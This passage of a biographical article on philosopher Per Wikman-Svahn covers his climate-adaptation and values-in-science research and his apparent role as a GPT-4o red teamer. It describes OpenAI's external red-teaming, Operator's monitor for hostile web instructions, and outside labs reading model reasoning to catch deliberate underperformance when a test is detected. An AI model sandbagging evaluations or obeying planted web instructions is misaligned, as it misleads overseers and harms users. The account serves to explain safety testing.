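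If the monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of quietly lapsing in each decade, it has a 34 per cent chance of lapsing within 80 years. A sea wall also needs maintenance, but it does not depend on a future official noticing a trigger. The authors chose Sweden because its administration is unusually effective, reasoning that if flexible plans are doubtful there, most other countries will find them harder still.

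Their evidence is mainly officials' doubts and the general history of Swedish administration. It includes no failed flexible climate plans, because few such plans have existed for long enough, and they call their answers partly speculative. They reasonably conclude that planners should not assume a flexible plan is robust, though they do not reject flexibility. This is also a reason to favour flexible measures that need little monitoring, such as a low wall with foundations strong enough for a higher one.

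Politics makes uncertainty harder to discuss. For *Robust municipal decision making?*, Wester (2022) interviewed officials from the three test municipalities. They found it useful to identify local vulnerabilities but hesitated to show a worst case to their superiors, who might think it too negative. Looking back on the programme, Wikman-Svahn and Carlsson Kanyama (2021) also listed as obstacles a lack of money and skills and poor information about how uncertain Sweden's future climate is. They compared robust methods to traditional defence planning, which deals with similarly large consequences and uncertainties. Wikman-Svahn probably knew this comparison from his time at FOI.

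The most recent study describes a web tool meant to remove the practical obstacles by calculating the safety margins and displaying the vulnerable places and pathways. Officials in five municipalities tested it in 2022, and one of them entered about 130 vulnerable places. In interviews, one official from each municipality praised it, especially for bringing departments together. Some liked being able to think about water levels without arguing over dates. They also complained that the tool did not cover flooding from heavy rain, a more urgent problem for them, or compare costs and benefits.

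These officials were somewhat more hopeful about flexible plans, provided that a municipality writes them into its formal planning documents. One was doubtful because the municipality sometimes investigated the same thing twice within two years. Five interviews with people the municipalities had picked are enough to show that officials can use the tool, but not that it leads to better decisions.

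### What should a coastal town protect?

A safety margin is useful only after people have decided what is worth protecting. Wedin and Wikman-Svahn (2021) addressed that question in *A Value Sensitive Scenario Planning Method for Adaptation*, using five workshops with municipal and regional planners from southern Sweden, where land uplift offsets less of the sea-level rise than elsewhere in Sweden. They combined scenario planning with value sensitive design, which the information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues first developed to take account of ethical values when designing information technology.

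The group first asked what would most affect a coastal municipality's ability to manage rising seas over the next 200 years. They used the answers to build five scenarios with different sea levels and political and economic conditions. The planners then listed values, from justice to working sewers, and discussed how well society could protect them in each scenario. They expected conflicts between the economy and the environment to worsen if resources were scarce. Strong regulation might help but would limit individual freedom. They thought walls would not be enough in the scenarios with the highest seas, and people would have to move.

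Wedin and Wikman-Svahn left changes in values out of the scenarios. They thought it plausible that people will still consider happiness good and suffering bad in 200 years. That assumption is reasonable for values this basic, but less so for others. They also acknowledged that a small group of planners had probably missed values that matter to other people.

A larger gap is that the method reveals conflicts between values but does not provide a way to settle them. The paper suggests connecting the method to an ethical theory. The prioritarian theory that Wikman-Svahn had defended with Lindblom is an obvious candidate because it specifies whose losses should count for more, but the paper does not apply it.

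### Should scientists keep values out of their work?

Planners get their sea-level projections from scientists, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can produce such figures without making value judgments. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that they cannot, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and in Rudner's view that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others.

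There are good reasons to want this division of labour. Voters do not choose climate scientists, and people with different politics can trust the same result only if it does not depend on the scientist's politics. A scientist's values can also lead to wishful thinking.

Wikman-Svahn had met the problem in radiation protection, where the ICRP defends its linear model partly as prudent. He returned to it in "The flow of values in environmental risk assessments", a chapter in a 2021 book on research ethics. In slides for a 2013 workshop, he had already urged ice-sheet scientists to ask, "What are the risks of being wrong?" and to explore the dangerous extremes of their projections, because that information can be very valuable to some decision-makers.

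His fullest work on the subject concerns climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. With two climate scientists and a philosopher, he examined where values enter estimates based on climate models, in Undorf, Pulkkinen and colleagues (2022), *How do value-judgements enter model-based assessments of climate sensitivity?*. In a summary of this research, *The role of values in climate science* (2022), Undorf and colleagues list the stages they considered:

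- choosing the research question;
- building the model;
- deriving the quantity of interest from it;
- combining the results of several models;
- publishing and communicating the findings.

Modellers, for example, have to adjust uncertain parameters, and this technical choice can make a model more accurate for one region than another. Communication involves a similar choice. A range that leaves out a third of the probability may suit a general summary, but it can mislead an engineer who mistakes its upper end for the worst case.

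Undorf and colleagues argue that scientists cannot avoid such value-laden choices by running the models again with different assumptions, or by using evidence from past climates and recent observations instead. Somebody still has to decide which assumptions to vary and how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

Other work supports part of this. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* (2024) argues that the panel's best estimate of climate sensitivity, 3 °C, depends on its authors' expertise and was not simply extracted from the literature. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, seek a more systematic way to combine experts' subjective judgments. But a subjective judgment need not be a value judgment. A scientist who distrusts a model because it handles clouds badly is making a judgment about physics. Showing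 that values matter requires evidence that the choice depends on what someone wants to know or which mistakes they most want to avoid.

Values do not necessarily make a result unreliable. *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization* (2023) considers the objection that tuning a model for a particular region is simply bias. It answers that this choice limits what people can learn from the model, but that what matters is whether it makes the information worse. A model tuned for Europe, for example, may still provide good evidence about Europe.

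Undorf and colleagues think scientists should first become aware of the values in their work, to avoid bias and to serve society's needs. Wikman-Svahn also helped organise the workshop that led to *The value of values in climate science* (2022), a comment in *Nature Climate Change* by Pulkkinen, Undorf, Bender and colleagues. He was one of its eleven authors, and Pulkkinen wrote most of it.

Being aware of values does not tell a modeller which ones to use, and this research complicates Wikman-Svahn's earlier advice. In *Values in (climate) science* (2021), Undorf and colleagues reported that existing norms for handling values fit climate modelling badly, and they called for norms better suited to climate science. Many people share the decisions, a model serves many purposes, and modellers often cannot predict how a technical choice will affect later results, so they cannot easily say what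 the risks of being wrong are.

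## What is known of his work on artificial intelligence?

The best evidence that Wikman-Svahn has worked on AI is an acknowledgement in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI thanks "Per Wikman-Svahn" as one of 97 individual external red teamers, people outside the company who test an AI system for harmful or unexpected behaviour.

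The list gives no affiliations, so only the name links the tester to the researcher at KTH. The double surname is rare and he has published under it since 2006, so the tester is very probably him. However, his KTH profile does not mention OpenAI, and no other source confirms the match.

### The GPT-4o tests

OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who between them spoke 45 languages. They had access to the model from early March to late June 2024, in four phases:

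| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development, in single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures, in single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved safety measures, in longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions, in live voice and video conversations on a phone |

The four groups add up to 170, so if the total was not far above 100, dozens of people took part in more than one phase. There is no record of which phases Wikman-Svahn joined.

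OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and try to get past its safety measures. They covered erotic and violent content, self-harm, misinformation, bias, privacy, fraud, copyright and scientific abilities. Because the model could hold a spoken conversation, they also looked at whether it would identify people by their voices, guess their personal characteristics or encourage them to treat it as human. The testers reported expertise in fields ranging from chemistry and law to child safety and AI alignment. OpenAI's partial list of these fields does not include philosophy or risk analysis.

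The model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) credit red teaming with discovering this problem in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. OpenAI responded by training the model to use only a few preset voices. It also built a classifier, a separate program that cuts off the conversation if the voice is not the approved one.

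In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4 per cent of its alarms in English and 5 per cent in other languages were false. That share could be much higher in ordinary use, because real imitations are rare and nearly every conversation could set off a false alarm. OpenAI accepts that the classifier may cut off more conversations than necessary.

The company also turned some of the testers' material into measurements it could repeat on later versions. Its published results cover requests to identify a speaker by voice. An early version refused 83 per cent of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98 per cent. The released version still refused 17 per cent of acceptable requests, such as requests to name the source of a famous quotation.

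Other problems had no complete fix. Testers could get the model to speak false information and conspiracy theories aloud, and some worried that an emotional voice would make these more convincing than text would. OpenAI studied persuasion in an experiment with more than 3,800 people in the United States. The model's audio clips shifted political opinions 78 per cent as much as recordings of humans did, and its spoken conversations 65 per cent as much as conversations with humans. OpenAI rated the voice a lower persuasion risk than the text. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but the experiment measured party preferences, not belief in conspiracy theories.

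OpenAI attributes such findings to the testers in general or to unnamed individuals, such as one who found that the model could follow research-level quantum physics, so nobody outside the project can tell what Wikman-Svahn tested or whether he found anything. His name on the list also doesn't indicate his opinion of the company, since OpenAI states that taking part is not an endorsement of its policies or its plans for releasing models.

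### The uses and limits of outside testers

Ahmad and colleagues, who describe the practice from OpenAI's side, give four reasons for using outsiders. Outsiders may find risks that nobody had thought of, or ways around existing safeguards. They may know things about law, medicine or the politics of a particular region that the company's staff do not. People may also trust the results more if the company has not done all the testing itself.

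Outside testers are particularly useful when a system is new and nobody yet knows what to measure. A standard test of written answers would not have revealed that GPT-4o could imitate its users' voices. Once people notice such a problem, the company can write an automatic test for it and run that test on every later version.

How independent the testers are is another matter. OpenAI chooses them, and its own staff usually make the first decisions about which subjects to test, because they know the model best. The testers can then widen the search. OpenAI also decides which version they see, and each choice has a drawback:

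- An early version without safeguards is useful for learning what the model can do, but it may be harder to use, and the findings may be out of date by the time of release.
- A nearly finished version has most of the safeguards but may lack others that depend on monitoring real users.
- The released product has all of them, but by then the public is already using it.

OpenAI tested successive versions of GPT-4o, which avoids relying on any single version. This can't remove the problem, because the company may change the model again in response to the last round of tests.

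Rare failures are hard to find at any stage. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 conversations, and 100 testers each hold 100 ordinary conversations with it. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them will see the failure. If the public holds 10 million conversations a day, it will happen about a thousand times a day. Testers can improve these odds by deliberately looking for failures, but they will mostly look for the kinds they think of. This is a good reason to recruit testers from many countries and professions.

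### Pay and confidentiality

OpenAI's terms for GPT-4o testers are not public, but some details are known about the testing of GPT-4, an earlier model. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen GPT-4 testers, including academics, teachers, lawyers and risk analysts. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months, and most of those interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. If OpenAI offered similar terms for GPT-4o, testing it would have been a small job compared with a research post.

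Testers may also be unable to discuss what they did. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of answers to the nonprofit's questions about AI safety, OpenAI reported that results from the red-teaming period are covered by a non-disclosure agreement or require its approval. The company has the final say on what goes into its system cards, but it shows evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it.

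Such an agreement could explain why Wikman-Svahn has not written about the tests, but he may also have had nothing to report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside assessors, one of which ends the duty of confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets. If the GPT-4o testers signed something similar, by the summer of 2026 they would have been free to discuss much of what they learned in the spring of 2024.

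### External testing after GPT-4o

OpenAI first brought in outside experts in early 2022, to test its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's earliest efforts as mainly manual, with people doing the testing. Developers can now combine manual and automated testing by having people write a first set of test questions and an AI model produce many more like them.

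Specialist organisations have also become more important. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released a version that produced text. In 2025, OpenAI gave outside laboratories early versions of GPT-5 before its release. Some could use versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's written reasoning. Reading the reasoning helps them notice when a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test, which they might miss if they saw only its answers.

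OpenAI separates this work from red teaming, which it now defines more narrowly as testing particular safeguards and supplying data for new evaluations. It has also asked outside experts to rate how much a model would help a beginner with dangerous biological work. For its open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, it asked outsiders to review its own experiments because few outsiders had the computing resources to repeat them.

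Other testing has included a public contest with a $500,000 prize pool for finding new weaknesses in the open-weight models (Weedon, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI*, August 2025). OpenAI has also worked with government institutes in the United States and Britain, which have tested its safeguards against biological misuse and looked for security flaws in its products.

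Individual testers still contributed to this. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, from January 2025, covers an AI agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and could encounter hostile instructions on a web page. After new discoveries in one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised its monitor's detection rate for such instructions from 79 to 99 per cent in a day.

Wikman-Svahn is not on the list of testers for Operator, or on the lists in OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* and *o3-mini System Card*, both from early 2025. This is weak evidence that he had stopped testing. About a third of the people on the GPT-4o list reappear on Operator's, so OpenAI often went back to the same testers, but most do not. OpenAI's credits for the o1 model thank red teamers without naming them, and the credits in its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) name only staff. GPT-4o is the only model for which a published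 list is known to include him.

### Earlier work on emerging technology

Wikman-Svahn had written about new technology long before these tests. Four years after the 2010 paper on technologies that could upset a society, he co-wrote one on robots, which KTH lists as *Co-evolutionary scenarios for creative prototyping of future robot systems for civil protection* (2014), by Carlsen, Johansson, Wikman-Svahn and Dreborg. Civil protection covers rescue services and preparation for disasters. In studies of technology, "co-evolution" usually means that machines and the society using them change each other. For example, a fire service that bought rescue robots might retrain its crews and then want different robots. A scenario that only added robots to today's fire service would miss this. Describing such a future in detail lets people criticise the idea before anyone has built the machine.

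Both papers are broadly relevant to AI, but they came out long before GPT-4o and are not evidence of what he thinks about language models. The same is true of a 2016 book chapter he co-wrote about another contested technology, climate engineering, and whether justice could oblige people to use it.

The SRPoiSE biography mentions his research into "autonomous systems", which may include the robot paper. Neither the biography nor any other source describes a role for him in the SRPoiSE network. The five selected publications in the biography, from 2021 to 2024, are about climate change and environmental risk.

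### No published work on AI ethics

KTH's list of his publications, updated on 2 August 2026, contains nothing on AI. The list is incomplete, since it also omits the 2010 and 2014 papers, so a missing title does not prove that he never wrote it. A longer selection on his KTH profile page includes those two papers but, as of September 2026, no paper on AI ethics. The page does not mention AI among his research interests or in his course titles.

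Philosophers at KTH do study AI. Hansson and Fröding (2024), in *Digital Technology in Healthcare*, surveyed the ethics of using it for diagnosis, treatment, medical decisions and record-keeping. Their survey came out a month after the GPT-4o card, and Wikman-Svahn was not an author.

He is also not known to have discussed AI ethics or AI alignment in any talk, research project or interview. He has written about ignored warnings and uncertain probabilities but has not publicly applied those ideas to the dangers of AI. If he did move into the field, the evidence is his participation in a test rather than any publication.
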